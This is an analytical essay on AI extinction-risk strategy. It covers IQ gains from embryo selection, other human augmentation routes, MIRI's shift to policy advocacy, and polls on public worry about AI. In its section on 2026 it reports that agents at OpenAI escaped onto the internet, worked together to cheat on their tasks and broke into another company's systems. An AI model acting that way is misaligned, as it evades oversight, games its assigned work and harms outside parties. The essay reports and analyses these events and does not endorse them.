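Companies already sell genetic screening of embryos to parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. The same procedure works for any trait that a genetic score can predict, including IQ. Parents going through IVF have several embryos, and they choose the one with the highest score. The expected gain in IQ points is

gain = 15 × E(n) × √(r²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score explains a share r² of the variation in IQ. The formula halves this share because the embryos are siblings, and siblings differ genetically only about half as much as people in general.

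With 10 embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variation, the square root is √0.05, or 0.224. The gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.224, or about 5 points. The actual gain would be somewhat smaller, because the best embryo may not implant, and these scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than those between strangers.

Having more embryos helps surprisingly little. A hundred would give 8.4 points, and gaining 50 points with this score would require roughly as many embryos as the Earth has atoms.

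Small gains could still matter if nearly everybody had them. If average IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 160 would almost quadruple. But a child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in 2027. That child would be 14 at the end of a 15-year halt that began now, and would be unlikely to do alignment research before about 2050.

### Stronger genetic methods

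The most detailed survey of the possible routes is tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). The goal is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that only one person in a trillion would reach naturally. The survey proposes making an embryo from a cell whose genome has far more of the variants that raise intelligence than any ordinary embryo's. Scientists could produce such a cell by editing it repeatedly, by combining the best chromosomes from several cells, or by putting cells through repeated rounds of the division that produces sperm and eggs and keeping the best each time.

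By 2024, a score already explained more than 12% of the variation in IQ. By tsvibt's calculation, each standard deviation of selection on such a score raises IQ by at least a third of a standard deviation. Ten standard deviations of selection would therefore add about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. For a child of average parents, that enormous gain would still be less than halfway to the goal.

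The main obstacle is that the cell also needs the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active, to develop into a healthy baby. Nobody had solved this in 2024. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 defence of reprogenetics (choosing or changing the genes of future children), still lists stem cell biology as the remaining work. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make the technique work within five to ten years.

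Some enthusiasts expect gains of much more than 50 IQ points. One person who works on gene editing calculated that combining the known kinds of variation in a single human would give a predicted IQ of 1,700, and noted that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. The same person conceded that nobody could create such a human, since the size of the birth canal alone would prevent it. The chickens also have serious health problems because their breeders cared more about growth than health.

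### Methods for adults

Yudkowsky told Patel there would be no time to raise children from scratch. He suggested comparing people's genomes with their accomplishments, working out which proteins matter, and giving those proteins to adults. He had such research in mind when his TIME article considered exempting AI for biology from the halt.

*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues that adult methods would probably take decades as well. Billions of living people provide data on which genes are linked to intelligence, but nobody has comparable data on treatments for adult brains. A researcher who tried one would wait perhaps a year for a single result. Animal tests are little help, because there is no good way to measure the relevant kind of intelligence in animals. The skull and the blood-brain barrier keep most treatments out, and an adult brain has lost much of the flexibility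 it had in childhood.

The particular methods all have problems of their own:

- **Gene editing in adult brains** would miss many cells and damage some DNA, and it comes too late for genes that do their work in childhood. tsvibt's optimistic limit is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.
- **Neurofeedback** would show people their own brain activity so that they could learn better habits of thought. Yudkowsky imagined a light that comes on whenever somebody reasons backwards from what they want to be true. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught people to think more clearly, hoped to do something like this but never had the money for a brain scanner. He would try again with a billion dollars. tsvibt expects the effect to be weak.
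- **Brain interfaces** had fewer than 10,000 connections in 2024, and a large gain in problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Each tenfold increase in connections may take several years, and at least two are necessary.

No method of enhancing adult intelligence has a clear path to a large effect. The genetic route does, but it would take about thirty years before any alignment work could begin: at least five to develop the technique and more than twenty for the children to grow up and train. Carlsmith thought a halt of a few years was achievable but one of several decades might be impossible.

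### Uploading

An uploaded human mind, once it existed, could be a much faster way out of a halt. If it ran at a hundred times human speed, it could do thirty years of alignment research in under four months. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one such proposal, presents uploading as a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive. It also suggests that people might have better reason to trust a simulated human than a language model.

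Creating an upload would be extremely hard. According to tsvibt's survey, scientists understand fairly well what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the slower processes that thinking also depends on. Even a complete map of a brain's wiring would not show these processes. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* predicts that uploading will take longer than the genetic route, and describes it as very dangerous.

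Part of the danger comes from projects that only partly succeed. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human upload would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad. Researchers would learn useful tricks from the brain long before they could copy a person, and AI developers would use them. A halt could reduce this danger by banning such uses, but inspectors would have to decide which brain research counted as AI research.

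### Whether there is time

Carl Shulman stated the timing objection in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023). He agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before AGI arrived, but he expected the available methods to achieve very little by then. He also thought enhanced people couldn't keep up with AI for more than a few weeks or months after AGI arrived, because AI would keep improving rapidly while their brains stayed much the same. They would have to help by making better decisions at the start, such as aligning the first AGI correctly.

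*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* concedes that the genetic route is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But it argues that nobody should be sure AGI will come that soon, and that having augmentation ready earlier is valuable if there is a fair chance that AGI is a long way off. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, its arrival means doom, and augmentation saves the world as soon as it is ready. The table shows how much is gained by having augmentation ready in year 40 instead of year 50. The rows for 5% and 10% follow the FAQ's example, and the other two extend it.

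| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Median wait | Extra chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 7.8 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01 points |

*New cause area* (2026), an appeal for funding, says that even one percentage point would be pretty good, which is right if the estimate can be trusted. But the benefit nearly disappears at 20% a year. The FAQ's case for a longer wait is that AI systems get most of their abilities from copying human writing and are still poor at coming up with new concepts. That argument is weaker now than when the FAQ appeared, because AI has advanced quickly in 2026, including in original research.

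The low rates in the table are more plausible if there is a halt, so augmentation and a halt depend on each other. The FAQ compares a halt without an exit plan to bailing a boat without patching the hull. If augmentation is the only exit, achieving it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

### A crash project without a halt

Yudkowsky listed a crash project to augment human intelligence, without a halt to AI development, among the options in his market, but he and Soares now reject that plan. They write that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't build an aligned superintelligence quickly during an arms race, so the AI companies would have to shut down first.

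There is still a case for starting the project before a halt. If the halt is short or fragile, spending its first years training scientists and building laboratories would be a waste. Very few people work on augmentation, so one more might make an unusually large difference. The FAQ asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on faster augmentation.

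A crash project might also make people less eager to build AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that the main stated reason for building AGI is abundance, including cures for diseases, and that millions of human geniuses could provide much of this. According to the FAQ, the effect would probably be small, because many people who build AI want money, power or status.

For the near-certain pessimist of the earlier examples, suppose a crash project has a 1% chance of finishing in time, and that success would lower the risk without a halt from 98% to 50%. That 1% chance lowers d0 by about half a percentage point. Raising the chance of a halt from 1% to 2% lowers the overall estimate by almost the same amount, so the choice depends on which one-point gain in probability is easier to achieve. Most of the known methods take decades, while a treaty could in principle take effect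 within months. Working toward a halt therefore seems better for most people, though perhaps not for those with relevant skills, such as stem cell biologists.

### Whether augmented people would keep their values

When Patel suggested breeding people to be both friendly and intelligent, Yudkowsky warned that selecting for one trait always changes others. He said that people bred to be nicer than anyone has ever been would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and that strange things would happen to them.

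Another argument he made in the same interview counts against the third premise. He told Patel that most parents would replace their children's DNA with a better material if it made the children healthier and their friends were all doing it, and that more intelligent people would be more willing to do so. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but the more options they have, the less they care about that. He meant this as a warning about AI. But if intelligence makes people comfortable with things that now seem bizarre, augmented people might come to want a future that the rest of us would hate. In his favour, losing interest in DNA is very different from losing interest in other people, and the most intelligent humans so far don't seem to be less kind than average.

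Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger of a power grab seriously, but they think it is manageable if the people being enhanced are already visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. These conditions suit adult volunteers quite well but are much harder to meet with the genetic route, because nobody knows at the start what the person will be like.

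The worry is greatest for uploads. tsvibt's survey notes that the deeper parts of the brain, which have the most to do with values, are also the hardest to model. Engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work, which might produce a mind with subtly inhuman values. *A world of competing human emulations* adds that even if the copies were perfect, some of the people copied might be cruel, and rivals willing to alter their uploads could outcompete those who kept theirs human.

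One participant in the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update also pointed out that even the nicest person might destroy everyone by accident after millions of subjective years with superhuman powers. Another suggested uploading many different people and upgrading them slowly together, so that none gets far ahead. That would help, but would give up some of the speed that makes uploading attractive.

### Whether they would build AI sooner

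More intelligent people might build dangerous AI faster. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so augmentation would speed it up more, and it is also harder for a treaty to control. Alignment research might benefit less, because it has fewer useful experiments to run and is harder to divide among researchers.

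Even if augmentation sped up alignment and AGI research equally, AGI could still come first. For example, if alignment would take sixty years at the present pace and AGI twenty, doubling the speed of both would cut these to thirty and ten. A halt changes this by holding back AGI research, but only if it also restrains people working on new algorithms at home.

tsvibt's main reply is a reversal test. Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. This is weaker than it looks. A humanity without gifted computer scientists would have no AI to fear, so someone could reasonably say that less intelligence would have been safer. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives another answer, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and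 a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

A better reply is that more intelligent researchers might understand the danger and stop. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously cleverer and better informed than they were. tsvibt admits that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. The evidence so far is mixed. Some very able scientists have left the AI industry to warn about it, but many others still work there.

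### Consent and unequal access

An embryo can't consent to genetic enhancement the way an adult can consent to a brain implant. tsvibt's survey lists this as a problem with the genetic route, which it also describes as the most politically contentious. It suggests in response that scientists could also select for good health and sanity, which answers part of the objection but doesn't settle what a child would owe to the people who created it to save the world. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the concern that parents would press such children into their own causes, which could include building AI. A decent programme would have to leave the children free to choose unrelated careers, such as music.

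tsvibt thinks that society would have good reason to insist on equal access once the expensive early stages were over, and that choosing only morally good people for augmentation would be both unfair and impractical. Wide access would also let the majority keep up with anyone who misused the technology. But it conflicts with the carefully chosen group that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If everybody can use augmentation, so can people who want to build AI, and if only a few can, the rest have reason to fear them. Countries might also quarrel over it at the very time when they need to cooperate on a halt.

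Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who dislike augmentation can still join them in shutting down AI development and argue about the rest later. That makes sense for building a coalition, but the coalition still needs a plan for ending the halt. If its members can't agree on one, the halt may grow harsher every year.

### Whether the same trust should extend to AI

Some critics have said that Yudkowsky's plan is the AI companies' plan with humans in place of AI, because both leave alignment to a more intelligent mind that nobody fully understands. They argue that if people shouldn't trust a complex system until they can analyse it piece by piece, they shouldn't trust a human with an IQ of 300 and the usual craving for status either. AI even has some advantages, because developers can copy it, test it thousands of times and alter it in ways that nobody would accept for a person.

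Patel made a similar point using the example of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer was brilliant and had strong opinions, but he did the job he was given. Yudkowsky answered that Oppenheimer had no way to turn a bomb project into control of the world, whereas an AI that designs another AI might have one. Patel also argued that models trained on human writing might end up with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared the models to actors, who don't become the characters they play.

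The comparison with actors shows that good behaviour can be misleading, but it doesn't show that an AI's motives must be bad. The better reason to treat humans differently is that we have billions of examples of them, and have seen how human motives hold up in minds as capable as von Neumann's. We have no such record for AI above human level. That record supports trusting somebody slightly more intelligent than von Neumann, but it gives much less support to trusting a person seven standard deviations above average, and very little to trusting an upgraded upload.

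If the critics are right about AI, that changes the catastrophe estimate more than augmentation does. A pessimist whose d0 is 98% might come to think there is a 20% chance that AI trained on human writing would be trustworthy enough for humanity to survive. The pessimist would then have to lower d0 to about 78%, even without a treaty or advances in biology.

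## Why MIRI turned to policy work while staying pessimistic

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that the institute would put policy ahead of alignment research, which had been its main concern for about twenty years. He wrote in the announcement that policy work would very probably fail, but MIRI chose it because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

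### From building AI to stopping it

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people interested in existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 it began the more engineering-heavy research that Soares judged a failure in 2020.

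MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up its views. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fools' Day essay, *Death with Dignity*, ostensibly announced the institute's new strategy. MIRI published the actual announcement 21 months later.

Bourgon gave MIRI three objectives, in order of priority: policy, communications and research. The policy work aimed to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. Communications would support this work by bringing MIRI's arguments into public debate. MIRI would go on funding some alignment research, but it doubted that this would produce results in time unless governments slowed AI down. Soares and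 Yudkowsky wanted to leave alignment to augmented humans in any case.

### Less hope in research, more in persuasion

Bourgon explained that MIRI used to put much more hope in a technical solution because a treaty would so obviously be hard to get and enforce. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because its attempts to persuade people had gone better than it expected.

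MIRI thought that alignment researchers had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most of them were not working on the central difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away, which made a research programme that needed thirty years look unpromising. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one forecast of 52.

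For the rise in its political hopes, Bourgon offered several pieces of evidence:

- Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and TIME article had gone over surprisingly well, and the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.
- Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their p(doom), while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon was one of the participants, and MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of 2023.

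The forum is the most telling of these because it involved people who write laws. In March 2023 Yudkowsky could not name anyone in government who seemed to understand the problem. But a senator can ask for a number without committing to anything, and some people read the TIME article to laugh at it. Nothing on the list shows that any official wanted a halt.

Bourgon called the change only "a glimmer of hope" and wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. He did not estimate the chance of catastrophe. The turn to policy is therefore mainly evidence of which plan MIRI thought least hopeless, and at most evidence that its pessimism had eased slightly. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) made the same comparison and added that the halt should last long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward".

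He had another argument that didn't depend on the public mood. Even if politicians rejected a halt now, early policy work could set precedents they could build on if a major but survivable AI disaster frightened them later. The argument is sensible, but it assumes governments would learn from the disaster. Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts that the American health agencies learned almost nothing from Covid.

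### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the overall choice in a note to the same update. She had a background in machine learning research and startups, according to Duleba in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*. Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought that over a longer period it was better at research than at politics and should keep a substantial focus on research.

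But she wanted that research to change. She thought MIRI could work on safety standards and on how regulators might use measurements of AI systems scientifically. In her view, government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for taking the risk seriously. She considered this a bigger problem than a shortage of philosophical arguments for the public. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

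Her point shows a gap in Bourgon's reasoning. He compared different plans' chances of success, but an organisation choosing its work should ask how much it can raise each chance. If MIRI could raise the chance of a halt by 0.01 percentage points and the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 points, it should stay with research even if a halt is more likely to succeed. MIRI's best reply is that a small group could make more difference in policy, because many people were already doing alignment research while hardly anyone else was openly asking governments for a global halt.

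Other readers doubted that a research institute could do political work. One asked how confident MIRI was that it could make the transition. Another welcomed the change but pointed out that MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that outreach requires different skills. MIRI later explained that its charity status also restricted what it could do in Washington, since American charities of its type may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

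The LessWrong user robo (2024) thought the turn had come too late and hadn't gone far enough. In one post from *robo's Shortform*, a series begun in March 2024, robo complained that the pessimists had spent ten years trying to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI. Asking governments to make it illegal had seemed gauche to them, so they were unprepared when the public turned out to be somewhat receptive. robo predicted a moment when 40% of people would realise that AI could take over, and asked who had a plan for it. This is a fair criticism of MIRI before 2023. It also weakens the objection about political skills, because if nobody with those skills was preparing for a halt, somebody without them had to start.

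Thiergart's low expectations for regulation look reasonable nearly three years later, since governments have not agreed to a halt. Some company leaders have also changed their views, as she hoped. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, and MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) welcomed the statement. But Anthropic's position is also close to MIRI's earlier public requests for an off switch, so it doesn't settle which approach worked better.

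### A strategy of bluntness

Gretta Duleba, who ran MIRI's communications, published a communications strategy in May 2024. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI believed nothing less would prevent disaster. It called this the most viable path but admitted it would not be easy. In the meantime, it would ask governments and companies for an off switch, a less drastic step.

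Duleba feared that the compromises politicians usually make to form coalitions would weaken any AI law until it was useless. The strategy rests on her conclusion that politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI therefore refused to soften its message. People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and conserve credibility. She replied that many other organisations already did this, and that plenty of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. She thought audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when they were being manipulated. Most importantly, she didn't believe a cautious message could motivate such drastic action. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, and accepted that some people might stop inviting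 it to meetings.

If one misaligned superintelligence means extinction, a law that makes one less likely this year may not be worth much, and MIRI's refusal to compromise makes sense. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 50% has more reason to accept partial measures. Still, MIRI's request for an off switch is a compromise, and probably a good one.

Duleba mainly wanted to reach politicians, their staff and their advisers, especially those advising on national security. She also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians like to please voters, and technical people, partly because they were most able to hold MIRI to a high standard. She did not expect to persuade a large majority of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think this was necessary. Carl Shulman held almost the opposite view, since he thought governments would follow those experts whatever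 the public wanted.

She said MIRI would not organise protests, build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities or try to make Yudkowsky more famous. MIRI was already short of his time and energy, and wanted somebody else to become its public face.

### A quiet year

The communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes a year spent largely on preparation. The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but they disagreed about how ordinary people would react to different arguments. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people in their own circles misunderstood MIRI, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to more typical audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba saw this as a major obstacle to finishing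 anything. The team missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website, and some members were disappointed by how little they had published.

Sceptics of the turn to policy work had predicted these problems, though a new team at any organization might have them. For 2025, Howe promised to err in the other direction by publishing on time even when the staff weren't fully happy with the wording.

Meanwhile, the attention that had encouraged MIRI was fading. In 2023 the media wanted more interviews than the institute could provide, but Howe reported that demand fell somewhat in 2024. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's 2026 podcast episode with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, describes a sharper change, in which people started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

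MIRI stayed in policy work instead of returning to research because its reasons for preferring policy had never depended on a surge of public concern, and it was as pessimistic as before about the technical problem. *The Problem* (2024), published online that December, gave the view of MIRI's researchers that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if somebody built it within the decade. Late in 2024 the institute also called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research, and its remaining hope lay in that joint action.

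### The technical governance team

MIRI's technical governance team works on how a halt could operate, so it does something close to what Thiergart wanted. In May 2025 it published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares four possible futures:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build an off switch and then use it.
- **A US national project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide.
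- **Light touch:** governments regulate AI about as lightly as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of sabotage:** countries hold one another back by sabotaging AI projects or threatening to.

The team judged that every path except the halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This judgment is about how dangerous each path would be, not how likely governments are to choose the halt.

The team, including Aaron Scher, then drafted the international agreement described earlier, which sets out limits on chips, training and research. Team members also helped with the European Union's code of practice for AI, and Scher spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board. A workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2026 accepted six more of the team's papers.

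### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and was the communications team's main project that year. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky explained why the book was so blunt. He accepted that the tone might put some people off, but thought somebody had to say "what's actually happening" and find out how people reacted. He had given Patel much the same reason in 2023 for calling for a halt he did not expect to get.

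The book calls extinction the default outcome but says the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate, since a disaster can be preventable and still very likely if the people who could prevent it probably won't.

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its unusually varied supporters included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Reviewers were divided. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, who already knew the arguments well, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but much less coherent. She complained that some examples don't quite make sense and that the authors never fully explain some of their premises. She also accused them of failing to change their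 views when AI turned out to be very different from what Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008.

A MIRI employee answered that the type of AI had never mattered much to the argument, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe. Whoever is right about the technology, the charge doesn't fit the authors' politics. In 2021 Yudkowsky saw little point in making the public afraid of AI, but in 2025 he published a bestseller for general readers.

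He told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if the world got an effective treaty shutting AI down and the book played some part in it. By that standard, it has not succeeded so far. The standard is very strict, since the book could make a treaty somewhat more likely and still not meet it.

### Money and results

By the end of 2025, MIRI planned to spend more on outreach than on research, even though most of its governance work counted as research. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Vermeer (2025) put the central budget for 2026 at $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The communications team had grown to about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and have $10 million left, enough for about fifteen months without new donations. It likes to have two years' worth of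 reserves, and it set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years.

The appeal reported "promising signs". Journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and conversations with politicians felt more productive than a year before. Several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, and Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. But Vermeer added that it was unclear how much of this would lead to action, and that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response. Most of these signs are MIRI's own impressions, and politicians tend to be polite about a visitor's book. The testimony is firmer evidence that MIRI has access to politicians, but it doesn't show that they agree with MIRI.

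One potential donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, including which projects had failed. An employee replied that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. The employee said donors should expect a lot of failures and "the occasional home run", and counted the book and the agent foundations research as successes. The employee thought the large research push that came to nothing had still been the right bet because it had a chance of being amazing.

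The donor was right to want more, since "we try unlikely things" can excuse almost any record. But policy work is unusually hard to judge. If a halt would come from a few meetings or one well-timed speech, MIRI could do very useful work for years without visible results, which would make it hard to distinguish from useless work.

### The year after the book

Politicians paid MIRI more attention in 2026. MIRI (2026) reported in its March newsletter that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book at a congressional hearing. Yudkowsky and Soares had also helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. At the end of April, Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. He said that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". Schumer had asked the guests at his forum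 for their p(doom) more than two years earlier, so Sanders's remark suggests that MIRI had read a good deal into Schumer's forum. Sanders was still hopeful, and compared the task to past cooperation on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

In June MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. It is meant to make readers who come for the other subjects more willing to listen to MIRI's views about the long-term danger. This is a softer approach than the one Duleba described in 2024, although the writers still promise to give their honest opinions.

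Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary that September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They wrote "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", gave away 1,000 electronic copies and asked for "all hands on deck". Their review of the year is mostly alarming. AI agents had learned to automate programming tasks that take hours, and Anthropic had built a model that could hack as well as a national government. Over the summer, agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet, worked together to cheat on their tasks and broken into another company's systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien evidently think more effort could still help, but they could think so whether they put the chance of survival at 0.5% or 20%.

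Later that autumn MIRI published a statement by Scher, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky. Scher wrote that MIRI had warned about extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had learned of the danger "only recently". MIRI also declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, following Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. These events came from inside the companies, where Thiergart had expected the most progress. MIRI had helped spread the argument for years, but it is hard to tell how much of the change it caused.

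In November MIRI used a video made with the agency Don't Panic to reach people who might never read a book about AI, and planned cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said the campaign was meant to show people what AI companies were signing them up for and let them refuse. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the attempt but doubted it would persuade newcomers, because the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten everything people love. rcc thought the video mostly convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Another LessWrong user thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

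Which of them is right depends on what the strategy needs from the public. Duleba's strategy needed politicians to understand the argument, but it mainly needed voters to press for regulation, and a video can add to that pressure without explaining much. However, voters who dislike AI without knowing why it might kill them may be satisfied with the kind of weak law Duleba feared.

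## Whether public concern has become binding limits on AI

For public concern to bring about a halt, people have to worry specifically about losing control of AI, because other worries lead to other laws. They also have to vote on the basis of that worry. Governments then have to pass binding limits on how capable AI may become, and rival states have to accept those limits too.

Good news about one step in such a chain may not change a catastrophe estimate much. Suppose someone gives each of these five steps even odds once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then 1 in 32, or about 3%. If polls removed all doubt that people are worried, that chance would double to 1 in 16. For the near-certain pessimist, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 98% without a halt and 50% with one, the doubling would lower the overall estimate from 96.5% to 95%. A halt could also happen without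 voters if leaders believed their scientific advisers, as in Carl Shulman's model.

### How worried people are

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% found it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll.

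Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used different wording. All five used random samples. The comparison leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because those can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample.

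More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, and by nearly six to one in the summer of 2026. Pew changed the wording slightly in between, but probably not enough to explain such a big shift. The reports Yudkowsky heard in 2023 left open whether outsiders had always disliked the idea of powerful AI or had become more alarmed as it improved, and Pew's results show that at least some of the alarm is new.

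Public feeling about AI is more positive in other countries than in the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that worry is high in Western countries. People who like AI might still accept a limit on it, but supporters of a worldwide halt can't assume that people everywhere feel as Americans do.

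### Extinction, jobs or electricity bills

Many people say they fear extinction when a pollster asks about it. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 38% is a better guide than the combined 73% to how many people take the danger seriously, because somebody who puts the risk at 1% could honestly say they were somewhat concerned.

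*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on what the government should treat as important. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, which American officials often give as the reason not to slow down.

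However, people can call everything on a list important, and they answer differently when they have to choose. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. The poll also asked about data centres, which probably made people think of their bills. Jobs come up in most other polls as well. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

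*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The essay attributes the fall to campaigners talking about extinction too much. The drop is hard to reconcile with the American polls, and a change in the wording or the list of answers could produce one that large. I would want to see the questionnaires before relying on the survey.

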